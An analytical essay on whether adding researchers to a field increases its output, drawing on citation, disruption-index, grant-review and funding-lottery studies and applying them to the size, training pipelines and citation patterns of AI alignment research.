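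Chu and Evans also concede that progress may happen in specialities smaller than the subjects in their data. A subject with 100,000 papers might consist of a hundred communities with 1,000 papers each, whose members read one another's work thoroughly. A 2021 blog post on their article suggests that new tools a small laboratory can test, such as CRISPR gene editing and deep learning, spread quickly even in crowded fields. Theories are harder to check, so they may spread more slowly.

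### The dispute over disruptive papers

Chu and Evans used another measure, the disruption index, which has since become the subject of an unusually bitter argument. The index counts three groups of later papers: those that cite a given paper but none of its references (i), those that cite the paper and at least one of its references (j), and those that cite only its references (k):

disruption index = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

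A value of 1 means the paper has completely replaced the work it was based on, and −1 means everyone who cites the paper also cites its references. If 10 later papers cite only the paper, 5 cite it along with its references, and 35 cite only the references, the index is (10 − 5) ÷ 50, or 0.1.

Chu and Evans found that papers in larger fields scored lower. The last row of the table shows their percentages multiplied by the number of papers.

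| Papers published in the field that year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers with an index above 0 | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share of papers among the 5% most disruptive | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Number of papers among the 5% most disruptive | 88 | 360 | 600 |

As a field grows, the share of its papers that are highly disruptive falls steeply, but their number still rises. When a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 papers, the number of highly disruptive papers quadruples, a rise of about 6% for every 10% more papers. Between 10,000 and 100,000 papers, the rise is only about 2% for every 10%. Even if we take the index at face value, larger fields produce more breakthroughs, but not in proportion to their size.

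The larger claim, that science as a whole has become less disruptive, comes from a 2023 *Nature* paper by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and, according to *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026), reported that the average index fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010.

Missing data can inflate the index. If a database is missing the reference list of the paper in the example, nobody appears to cite its references, so all 15 papers that cite it go into group i and the index jumps from 0.1 to 1. On August 12, 2026, *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues, who argued that this had happened on a large scale. According to The Economist, they identified about 970,000 papers with the maximum score, most of which appeared to have no references. They checked 100 papers that appeared to have none and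 found that 93 did. Missing references were more common among older papers, which made early science look more disruptive than it was. VUB (2026), the Brussels university where Holst works, says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this doesn't prove science is becoming more groundbreaking.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), a preprint of their response, Park, Leahey and Funk objected that Holst and colleagues had used a different, messier database, in which a fifth of the entries they could match were not research. It included 456 *For Dummies* guides and some *Captain Underpants* books, which do not cite other work. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked, 48 were also in the Web of Science, the main source for the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references recorded correctly there. This is a strong reply to that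 check, since it suggests that many of the errors were in the critics' database. Holst has said his team also reconstructed the original Web of Science analysis and got the same result, but Funk says they did this improperly.

Park and colleagues also repeated the analysis in the critics' database without the reference-free papers, and average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. If the index is sound, this decline is real, but it is much less dramatic than a fall of 90%. It is about as large as the shift towards citing older papers over the same period.

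Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that growth in the number of papers and references by itself lowers scores on the index. In the example, if longer reference lists raise the number of papers that cite the references but not the paper itself from 35 to 135, the index falls from 0.1 to 0.03, although the paper is no less original. After re-analysing the data, they suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. An earlier version of their paper describes similar work on patents by Macher and colleagues, who corrected for missing citations and found rising disruption in several areas of technology. Citation inflation also affects Chu and Evans's comparison, since large fields have more papers and longer reference lists.

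Park and colleagues reply that nearly 100 studies have found a decline, some using measures that don't rely on citations, and that disruptiveness is rising in young fields such as AI. Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, wrote in October that the dispute was still not fully resolved but that a compromise might be emerging. The outcome matters less for the question of field size than it might seem. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, describes his team's finding as breakthroughs making up a shrinking share of a fast-growing literature, and the number of breakthroughs can still grow while their share shrinks, as in the table above.

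### Three models of a growing field

How much a field gains from growth also depends on how its results combine, even if researchers don't crowd one another and newcomers are as good as existing researchers. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 to 1,100 equally able researchers, and each independently produces one result of unpredictable value.

If the value of the results adds up, the field expects to gain 10%.

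If only the best result counts, the gain is smaller, because the new researchers help only when one of them beats everyone else. The size of the gain depends on how often very large values occur. In a Pareto distribution, the share of results worth more than x is (m ÷ x)^α, where m is the smallest possible value and a lower α means a heavier tail. The best of N results then typically grows in proportion to N^(1/α). With α = 2, the typical best result is about 38 times m for 1,000 researchers and 39.8 times m for 1,100, a gain of about 5%. ("Typical" here means that the best result has an even chance of being higher.)

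In a lognormal distribution, very large values are rarer. The typical best of N results is e^(σz) times the median, where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction 0.69 ÷ N of the area above it. With σ = 1.14, which roughly fits citations to papers, z rises from 3.198 to 3.225 as the field grows, so the best result goes from about 38.3 to 39.5 times the median, a gain of about 3%.

These gains are averages over very unequal outcomes. When 100 newcomers bring a field to 1,100 equally able people, there is about a 9% chance (100 ÷ 1,100) that one of the newcomers produces the best result, and a 91% chance that they add nothing to it.

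When only the best result counts, 999 of the original 1,000 researchers add nothing, so the claim that most research is useless is literally true. The median contribution is zero, and the average is a thousandth of the best result. Each newcomer is still expected to add about half of that average with the Pareto tail, and about a third with the lognormal tail.

The Pareto model also shows how good science could have grown more slowly than science as a whole, as Price observed, without any fall in talent or standards. With α = 2, the best result grows with the square root of the number of researchers, even though everyone is equally able.

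### Weaker newcomers

Now suppose the newcomers are weaker, so each of their results is worth only 80% or 50% as much as an existing researcher's would have been with the same luck.

| Value of newcomers' results, relative to existing researchers | Results add up | Only the best counts, Pareto tail | Only the best counts, lognormal tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
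| 50% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

A newcomer who is half as good as existing researchers adds half as much when results add up, but much less when only the best result counts, because such newcomers rarely beat the best of 1,000 stronger people. With the Pareto tail, 100 of these newcomers are as likely to do so as 25 researchers as good as the existing ones (0.5² = 0.25). With the lognormal tail, they are as likely to do so as about 10.

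However, newcomers who are worse on average may also be more varied. In the lognormal model, if their median result is 20% lower but their σ is 1.3 instead of 1.14, their average result is about 3% below that of existing researchers. But they are about twice as likely to produce something extraordinary, and the field's best result improves by roughly 7% instead of 3%. This may partly explain why outsiders who entered a subfield after a star's death wrote a disproportionate share of its highly cited papers. If a field's best result matters most, it might therefore be better to recruit people with unusual backgrounds than to insist on candidates who resemble its current members.

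These calculations also assume that newcomers make independent attempts. If half of the 100 newcomers repeat what somebody else has done, the field has 50 new attempts instead of 100, and the gains in the top row fall by about half.

### Which model fits which problem

Results add up when each is useful regardless of the others, as with trials of treatments for different diseases or surveys of different species. A good asthma trial helps doctors treat asthma even if someone else has run a better trial on arthritis. The 10% gain continues only while equally valuable tasks remain.

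When many people attempt the same task and users need only one answer, only the best result matters. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) covers 2,067 competitions on Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to make the most accurate predictions. The competitions received almost 5.8 million entries, or about 2,800 each, but a company that wants a prediction model needs only the best one. Scores in such competitions often have a ceiling, so the gain from more entrants is smaller than either tail implies. If entries are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 1,000 scores about 99.9.

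A single field can contain both patterns. The same study tracks 143,343 protein structures submitted to a public database, grouped into 3,644 clusters of similar proteins. Researchers who improve the model of an already mapped protein compete to produce the best version, while those who map a new protein add to the collection. A newcomer's expected contribution can therefore be much larger on a neglected protein, even with the same skill.

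It is hard to know whether a Pareto or a lognormal tail fits better, because the two differ in the rarest results, and any field has few of those. A lognormal tail is more natural if value comes from multiplying many moderate advantages, and a Pareto tail if a single idea can open up gains of almost any size. For a small expansion of the field, the choice of tail matters less than whether the values of the results add together at all.

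In some fields, success depends on whether anyone finds one specific solution, such as a proof or a vaccine. If each of 1,000 researchers has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, the field's chance is about 63%, and another 100 people raise it to 67%. If the problem is so hard that each has only a 1 in 100,000 chance, the extra 100 people raise the field's chance from about 1.0% to 1.1%, a relative increase of almost exactly 10%. Two people are then very unlikely to both succeed, so there is little duplication, and the newcomers add about as much per person as everyone else. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, success was almost certain already, and 100 more people can only make it come sooner.

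## Studies of whether the best work can be predicted

In the models of a growing field, the best result could come from anyone, so the field has to admit many people to get a few great discoveries. If hiring committees could identify the best researchers in advance, the field could stay small. Most fields probably lie somewhere in between, so we need to know how much of the difference between researchers is predictable.

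The skew in citations is an ex post difference, meaning one that appears once the results are in. An ex ante difference is one that somebody could have predicted. Lottery tickets are all worth the same ex ante, even though their winnings differ enormously ex post.

### Where a scientist's best paper falls

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any paper in between. Shuffling the order of each physicist's papers did not change the overall pattern. They call this the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won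 one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

Physicists tended to publish their most cited paper early or in mid-career, but changes in the number of papers they wrote each year fully explain this. If a physicist will write 50 papers, there is a 60% chance after the first 20 that their most cited paper is still to come. A committee that rejects people for not yet having a famous paper will therefore often be wrong.

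The rule seems to hold quite widely. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same pattern for artists, including film directors and musicians. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found one exception among the samples tested, university faculty in the years around their tenure decision. Liu and colleagues (2018), as described in Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?*, found that scientists have hot streaks. A scientist's best and second-best papers therefore tend to be close together, but a streak can start at any point in a career.

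### A personal factor and luck

The timing of the best paper is random, but its level is not. Physicists whose other papers were well cited also had more highly cited best papers than chance would produce. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed that the citations c to a paper are the product of two numbers:

c = Q × p

Here p is the luck of the project, drawn from the same distribution for everyone, and Q is a personal factor that stays constant throughout a career. To estimate Q, they subtract the average logarithm of p (0.92) from the average logarithm of a scientist's citations, then take the exponential of the result. For someone whose papers typically get 10 citations, Q is 10 ÷ e^0.92, or about 4.

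For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would explain. Ranking scientists by Q also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers.

Luck still dominates any single paper. The log-variance is 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q, so Q accounts for only 0.21 ÷ 1.14, or 18%, of the variation between papers. Luck averages out as papers accumulate. After n papers, the share of the variation in scientists' average log citations that reflects Q is

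0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.93 ÷ n)

This is 40% after three papers and 82% after 20. We can use these figures to calculate how much a committee would gain by choosing the 10% of candidates with the highest estimated Q, if everyone went on to write the same number of papers.

| What the committee knows about each candidate | Share of all candidates' future citations that the chosen tenth would receive |
|---|---|
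| Nothing | 10% |
| Ten years of citations to three papers | 16% |
| Ten years of citations to 20 papers | 19% |
| The exact value of Q | 21% |

In this model, a committee that knew every candidate's Q exactly and kept only the tenth with the highest Q would still lose 79% of the field's citations. The model's most cited tenth of papers receive about 42% of citations, but much of that concentration comes from luck that no committee could predict.

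Selecting scientists works better if only exceptional papers matter. On the same figures, the top tenth of scientists by Q write slightly more than half of the most cited 0.1% of papers. A field that could identify these scientists and employed only them would have a tenth of the staff, but it would lose more than 40% of those papers.

Real committees have less information than the table is based on. Daniel and Todd point out that judging a scientist by ten years of citations to their first six years of papers means waiting 16 years, and that most applicants for a first post have only a few papers. Even predictions based on 20 papers were often wrong. The predicted h-index (the largest number h such that h of a scientist's papers have at least h citations each) was off by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of the scientists who went on to write more than 70 papers.

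The sample also differs from a pool of applicants. It contains 2,887 physicists, about 1% of the 236,884 in the database, and Sinatra and colleagues say their data leave out young scientists who left academia early. If many of those people had a low Q, applicants differ more in Q than assumed in the table, and selection helps more.

Q may not measure talent either. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that it could depend on a scientist's education, institution or field. Wang told Kellogg Insight, in *Why a Scientist’s Big Break May Be Just Around the Corner* (2016), that a high Q doesn't necessarily make someone a better researcher, only better at turning a topic into a highly cited paper. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) describes simulations of a random citation process that give results similar to those behind the Q model. If Q comes partly from working in a good laboratory,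 a field could raise newcomers' Q by placing them in good laboratories, which would do more for its total output than choosing among them.

### Predicted and observed differences between people

In 2021, Daniel and Todd reviewed research on many occupations to find out how large the differences in performance are that can be predicted beforehand. Measured afterward, the top 1%'s share of output ranges from about 3–4% among cooks and mail carriers to over 80% among start-ups funded by Y Combinator, where output is measured by company value.

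These studies show that a measure can predict performance and still predict only small differences between people. Suppose performance is the product of something measurable, X, and an independent factor that nobody can measure, such as luck. A person's expected performance is then X multiplied by average luck, so predicted performance is only as unequal as X. If people buy between one and five lottery tickets each, the biggest buyer can expect to win five times as much as the smallest, even though one person will end up with the whole prize.

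Their strongest evidence for large ex ante differences comes from science, mainly Sinatra and colleagues' data. The table shows their calculations from the fitted model.

| | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Luck of a single paper (p) | 38% | 8.7% |
| Citations over a whole career | 34% | 7.2% |
| Papers over a whole career | 24% | 4.0% |
| Personal factor (Q) | 21% | 3.1% |
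| For comparison: right half of a bell curve | 26% | 3.6% |

Daniel and Todd call scientific achievement heavy-tailed ex ante, but the top 1% of scientists have a smaller share of total Q than they would if Q followed the right half of a bell curve. Daniel and Todd also attribute differences in career citations mainly to Q, although the number of papers varies more (a log-variance of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for Q).

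When they posted the review on an online forum, one commenter objected to the term "heavy-tailed" on similar grounds. Any lognormal distribution is mathematically heavy-tailed, but if its log-variance is 0.1, the top 1% hold only about 2% of the total. The review advises readers to ask how heavy a tail is instead of whether it is heavy. Other commenters thought that citations and book sales exaggerate differences in quality, because readers disproportionately choose whatever is slightly better or better known. One asked whether it was worth paying a thousand times more for the best scientist if the second best would produce almost the same work and the best would use it anyway.

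The commenters also doubted that results from winner-takes-most fields apply to ordinary hiring. Almost all of Daniel and Todd's direct evidence of heavy-tailed predictions does come from science. They believe the pattern is common in complex work, but they call this a guess based on general impressions, and the review made them slightly less confident in it.

The other scientific evidence they cite comes from mathematics. Each additional point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with a maximum score of 42, goes with 4.5% more citations later, so a contestant who scores ten points more than another can expect about 55% more citations. That is a useful prediction from a test taken before university, but the differences between mathematicians' actual records are far larger. Olympiad results predict extreme success better. Gold medallists were about a hundred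 times as likely as people with doctorates from the top ten programmes to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

80,000 Hours concludes from the review that differences in expected future output are usually smaller than past records suggest, but it also advises that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply someone's expected output several times. The physics data don't support such a large effect. Q is about 1.5 times the median at the 80th percentile and 2.1 times at the 95th, a gain of roughly 45% in citations per paper, and total career citations only about double over the same range.

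### Reviewers' scores and later results

Grant reviewers judge a specific project and can read the proposal as well as the applicant's CV. In a 2015 *Science* paper, two economists analyzed 137,215 standard NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Each application's percentile score showed its rank among those the same panel reviewed, and lower scores were better. The economists compared grants from the same panel and year, and controlled for the applicant's publications, experience, earlier grants and institution.

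Grants with scores one standard deviation worse, about ten points, produced 7.3% fewer publications and 14.8% fewer citations. The difference was larger for rarer successes, with 16% fewer papers among the most cited 5% and 22% fewer among the most cited 0.1%. Reviewers therefore saw something in the proposals that the CVs did not show, and they were better at spotting potential hits than at screening out projects that would lead to little-cited papers.

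Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since applications with worse scores are now rarely funded. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If the NIH had funded only half of these projects, choosing them by score, a project that turned out to be in the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of a grant, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

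The two results are compatible because an average difference can be useful even when individual outcomes vary widely. Grants in the full data set averaged 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 14.8% difference is 43 citations, or 0.075 standard deviations. Squaring that gives 0.6%, so the economists' estimate implies that scores explain less than 1% of the variation in citations, much as Fang and colleagues found. A funder with thousands of grants would still benefit from the difference, though an applicant would hardly notice it.

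### Restriction of range

Scores also look less informative when we compare only funded grants, because those grants' scores vary less. Percentile scores for all applications run from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29. In Fang and colleagues' sample, the standard deviation was 5.6.

A standard correction estimates the correlation in the whole pool, ρ, from the correlation r in the restricted group and the ratio u of the two standard deviations:

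ρ = (r ÷ u) ÷ √(1 − r² + (r ÷ u)²)

Fang and colleagues' r was about 0.09 and u is 5.6 ÷ 29, or 0.19, which gives a ρ of about 0.42 for the whole pool. This is too high because the formula assumes that citations fall in a straight line as percentile scores rise. Citations fell by 9.6 per point in their sample, and at that rate the expected number would reach zero at around the 45th percentile and be negative beyond it. If citations instead fall by 2% per point, the economists' estimate before any controls, and vary around their average as much as they do among funded grants, the correlation is about 0.24. Reviewers' scores would then explain about 6% of the variation in citations across the whole pool.

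Nobody can check this directly, because the NIH did not fund most of the rejected projects and a grant may itself raise output. Psychologists have had the same problem with intelligence tests. Daniel and Todd cite two meta-analyses of much the same data that estimated the correlation between test scores and job performance at 0.51 and 0.22. The estimates differ partly because the meta-analyses corrected for restricted range differently.

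These estimates suggest roughly what happens when a funder expands from the best-scored 10% of applications to the best-scored 20%. The new grants have an average percentile score of about 15, compared with 5 for the old ones, so each should bring about 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer of the rarest hits than an old grant. The new grants are only slightly worse, which fits the finding that low-priority NIH grants led directly to drug patents nearly as often as others.

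### Funding lotteries

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and then choose among them by lottery. If the budget covers half of that group, a lottery moves the average percentile score of funded grants from 5 to 10, where lower is better. The economists' estimates imply that the funded grants would then produce about 8% fewer citations and 12% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%. The 12% may be too low, because the link between scores and hits was strongest among the very best-scored applications. A lottery could still be worthwhile if it saved reviewers and applicants enough time.

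Several funders have tried partial lotteries, in which reviewers first remove weak proposals. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* names the Health Research Council of New Zealand as the first major agency to do so, in 2013. It also mentions the worry that lotteries may weaken public trust and frustrate researchers who want funding to depend on merit.

The New Zealand scheme also produced a randomised trial, *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024), which followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (plausible range 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). Philip Clarke, one of the team, called the results inconclusive in an account published by HERC, an Oxford research centre. The range for publications includes the 7%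 gain that Jacob and Lefgren found at the NIH. The trial measured what a grant does for its holder, so it gives little evidence on whether reviewers can tell good projects from better ones.

A German scheme tests that more directly. From 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" programme had a jury choose the best 15 to 20 proposals from a shortlist of 80 to 120 in each round. The foundation then drew further winners by lottery from all the eligible proposals, including those the jury had already chosen. Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues (2026), in *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, report that projects chosen by the jury and by lot did not differ on standard measures such as publications and patent applications. More women and early-career researchers won grants under the scheme.

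This is evidence against a large advantage for the jury, but a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed. If each group had 75 projects and their citations varied as much as those of NIH grants, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be about a third of the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% advantage, the foundation would have needed about 2,800 projects in each group. Publication counts vary less than citations, so comparing them takes fewer projects, but they are a worse measure of rare breakthroughs.

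Larger lotteries may eventually help. The British Academy has extended its lottery for small grants in the humanities and social sciences to 2028, partly because three years were too few to judge the resulting research (*Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025). Another German funder held its lottery before peer review, so reviewers had to read only the proposals that were drawn. *Lottery before peer review* puts the economic cost of this process at 68% less than that of a conventional one.

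### Who applies when places are scarce

All of these studies cover only people who had already applied. Cole and Cole's main worry about a smaller physics profession was what they called self-selection, in which bright students might never apply and so could not be chosen.

Suppose 20 of a field's 200 applicants are outstanding and the field has 100 places. If committees can identify all 20, the field could cut its places to 50 without losing any of them. But if the cut persuades half of the outstanding applicants to become doctors or engineers instead, the field loses ten of them, even though its committees can identify them all.

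Poor prediction makes this worse. The best students have little reason to fear a cut if committees choose accurately, but being good offers little protection when selection is as noisy as in Fang and colleagues' data. Halving the number of grants would lower a strong project's chance of funding from 58% to roughly 30%, and people with attractive alternatives can leave most easily. They won't all be the best researchers, but a cut meant to remove the weakest could also remove many of the strongest.

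The effect can also work in the other direction. Applications to the British Academy's scheme rose by about 70% after it introduced the lottery, and around 60% of applicants have passed the quality threshold in each round since. At least some of the new applicants therefore met the threshold, although the academy did not say what share would have done so before the change. Some of the increase may also come from people who expected a quicker application, rather than people previously put off by poor odds.

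Higher pay could offset the loss of research positions by drawing talented people away from technology companies and hedge funds. Nintil calculates that $5 billion a year would pay 10,000 top scientists $500,000 each to research whatever they liked. But a funder could identify those scientists with any confidence only after they had published for years, so the field would still need enough junior positions for them to build a record.

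## What the evidence implies for the marginal alignment researcher

Most of the evidence so far comes from physics, medicine and mathematics, which are older and much larger than alignment research. Several people in alignment accept that most work in their field is poor, as it is elsewhere, but they draw very different conclusions about who should join.

### The dispute over who should join

In March 2026, a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that "Most work in any field is useless." The commenter mainly argued that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand AI and its risks, or by building tools that help governments and companies coordinate, and very little through research. But the commenter also thought that a few neglected technical approaches deserved a good deal of investment. On that view, a newcomer could add a lot by choosing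 the right project, even if the typical project adds nothing.

Asya Bergal, who wrote the post, makes grants at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety. Bergal thinks many of the people the larger safety organisations now hire would have more impact by founding or joining organisations that bring others into the field. The basic argument is that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem almost doubles their own lifetime impact.

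Bergal's team surveyed 329 people in 2023, and 60% listed a programme or organisation that the team funded among the top four influences on their careers. Bergal warns that some respondents came from those organisations, that respondents knew who was running the survey, and that the answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022. People who name a university group as an influence might have found the field without it.

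The multiplier applies to whatever a recruit adds. If a typical newcomer adds nothing to alignment, persuading ten of them to join adds nothing either. So Bergal's case depends on newcomers making a positive marginal contribution, in research or in some other job.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has moved away from broad recruitment. He used to suspect that the first people to worry about advanced AI had simply been lucky. He now thinks they were unusually good, that they still do much of the field's best thinking, and that outreach should aim at exceptional people.

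His own history is a reason to doubt this. By his account, he needed a lot of social proof before he joined the field, and he improved because he happened to spend time around outstanding people. A recruiter looking only for people who needed no encouragement would have missed him. One recent newcomer he says he respects is Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety lab Apollo Research. Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo would not exist without MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. Others replied to Ngo that finding the best people is expensive and error-prone, so the arguments have to circulate widely to reach them.

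The early figures have also had more time to develop their ideas and attract readers, and we know their names because they succeeded, so we can see what sets them apart only in hindsight. Even in the physics data, where a scientist's past papers were a much better guide than anything a recruiter has, keeping only the most promising tenth of scientists would have lost the field more than 40% of the rarest successes.

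John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks most of the field avoids the hard problem of finding methods that will still work on much more capable systems. He compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. In one of his examples, a newcomer spends months trying to get an AI to reveal what it knows, realises that nothing has worked, and moves to AI policy. Another works on having AIs debate each other, gets some small results and stays. Over time, he argues, the field fills up with people whose problems produced at least some results. He would like to recruit people with a broad technical education, such as physicists who have finished their doctorates.

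One reply accused Wentworth of comparing alignment research with an ideal that no field meets. Experts on language long insisted that neural networks only imitated understanding, and some of the papers that led to today's AI systems attracted little notice when they came out. Anyone who judged AI research by its typical paper in those years would have missed the progress. Wentworth agreed that most work in any field is poor and that this doesn't prevent progress, but he complained that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. He also accepted that interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, might solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expects it to have.

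Others disputed his examples. They thought he had dismissed debate and similar methods because of theoretical objections that nobody had shown to be fatal. They also thought that theorists who never test their ideas can go wrong for years without noticing.

The early work of newcomers is also a poor guide to what they will do later. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that his first AI safety internship was "kind of useless" in its impact, and that the next two were not much better. Anyone who had measured his contribution after one year would have put it near zero, but he then joined Anthropic, found a good mentor and discovered that interpretability suited him. Bergal chose these stories to illustrate success, so they leave out people who never improved.

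### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) appears to be the newest full count. It estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. A curve fitted to the technical numbers rises by 21% a year, which would mean roughly 730 technical staff in 2026.

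These numbers are probably too low. The author estimated each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and publications, and a commenter calculated from earlier corrections that the true number might be 1.5 to 2 times as high. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has taught nearly 1,000 people who now work full-time in AI safety. If the field had only 1,100 people, almost all would have taken a BlueDot course. 80,000 Hours may also count some jobs that the 2025 analysis leaves out.

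Many more people are training for research than there seem to be new research jobs. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. A base of 600 technical posts growing at 21% a year adds about 126 posts a year. Even if the true base is twice as large, there would be only one new post for every eight fellows.

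This comparison exaggerates the shortage. Some people complete several fellowships, some are students who aren't looking for a job yet, and others replace people who leave. MATS says 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. But if jobs are scarce, an additional fellow may only take a job that another fellow would have filled, as happened when Soviet mathematicians competed with Americans for a fixed number of jobs. Funding could change this faster than it did in mathematics. A commenter under Bergal's post expects AI safety funding to grow a great deal as people at Anthropic give away their wealth, which would make good candidates scarce instead of jobs.

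### Selection at MATS

MATS is one of the field's best-known training programmes and has the most detailed public records. It accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the summer 2026 figures.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
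| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS accepted 5.7% of applicants, but others may also have been able to do useful work. Mentors ranked 63 people whom MATS then put on a waiting list. If the programme had been 50% larger, it could have filled the extra places with people its mentors had already considered worth ranking. The next person admitted would probably have been slightly weaker than the last, but much stronger than the average applicant.

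*MATS mentor selection* reports that in the winter of 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 scholars and MATS expected to accept 80, so mentors' time did not limit the number of scholars.

The applicants don't seem to have become less qualified either, at least until recently. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that the share with doctorates rose from 20% to 28% between the sixth and ninth cohorts. Completed applications then rose from 1,296 for the ninth cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, but the tenth cohort's listed education levels add up to only 75%, so they are hard to compare with the others. A doctorate is also a rough measure of whether someone will be good at alignment research.

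### How unequal alignment research is

Nobody appears to have published a study of how citations are spread within alignment research. The closest is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which covers 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 20,690 authors, 22% had two or more papers. Lotka's law would predict 39%, so a larger share than usual published only once. However, the study covers coauthorship rather than citations, and it leaves out preprints, which are an important outlet for alignment research.

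Citations are also spread unevenly in neighbouring fields. *Whose fairness?* (2026) covers 692 papers on bias in AI. The median paper had between 2.5 and 13 citations, depending on the topic, and a handful had far more. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) gives an average of about 48 citations for papers on the safety of language models that do not introduce a benchmark (a standard test), and a lower average for those that do, but these averages don't show how unevenly the citations are spread.

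We can make a rough estimate of how unevenly citations are spread across MATS papers from three numbers MATS publishes: more than 215 publications, more than 17,000 citations, and an h-index of 59. The average paper therefore has about 79 citations, and about 59 papers, or 27%, have at least 59 each. The lognormal distribution that fits both facts has a log-variance of about 2.5.

| | Typical field (log-variance 1.3) | MATS papers (log-variance about 2.5) |
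|---|---|---|
| Share of citations held by the top 10% of papers | 44% | 61% |
| Share held by the bottom half | 13% | 6% |
| Median as a fraction of the mean | 0.52 | 0.29 |

On this estimate the median MATS paper has about 23 citations. The estimate probably exaggerates the inequality in citations, because the papers come from four different years and the newest have had little time to be cited. MATS could produce a much better estimate from its own data. Its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes a tracker of papers and citations with 584 entries for fellows from five cohorts. MATS analysts used the tracker to examine whether applications predict later publications, and they expected only a weak relationship.

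As in other fields, though, the expected number of citations for an additional paper is the average, 79, not the median, 23.

### Crowding

In Chu and Evans's comparison, crowding was mildest in the smallest fields, which published 1,000 papers a year. Roytburg and Miller found about 3,500 conference papers at least partly about safety, or about 600 a year. Counting preprints and blog posts would raise that number, but a determined reader could still follow much of the field.

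But alignment researchers also publish within machine learning, which is much more crowded. The same twelve conferences published 102,329 papers over the period, or more than 17,000 a year. An alignment paper has to compete with all of them if it needs to persuade engineers at AI companies, but not if it only needs to reach other alignment researchers.

A small field is more likely to suffer from too many people choosing the same topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025, splitting credit for each paper among its institutions. Safety and reliability accounted for 255 of the companies' 1,272 papers and 438 of the universities' 3,140. The companies concentrated on testing and model alignment, and published little on policy or risks that appear after a product's release.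 If several groups are already running similar tests, a newcomer who runs another may add almost nothing, but might add a lot by studying a neglected risk or building a tool the other groups can use.

### Citations before anyone knows what works

Research that traced medicines back to their origins started from drugs that worked. Alignment research has no equivalent yet, because its most important aim is to ensure that AI systems more capable than today's behave as people intend. Until those systems exist, nobody can be sure which papers helped. Citations show which papers alignment researchers currently find useful or interesting.

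Citation counts are a less reliable measure of quality in alignment than in physics, where later experiments can overturn a popular idea. If Wentworth is right that poor alignment work spreads best, highly cited papers could be worse than obscure ones. His critic's example of important AI papers that few people noticed also casts doubt on citations. The two disagree about whether alignment is making progress, but neither could settle that with citation counts.

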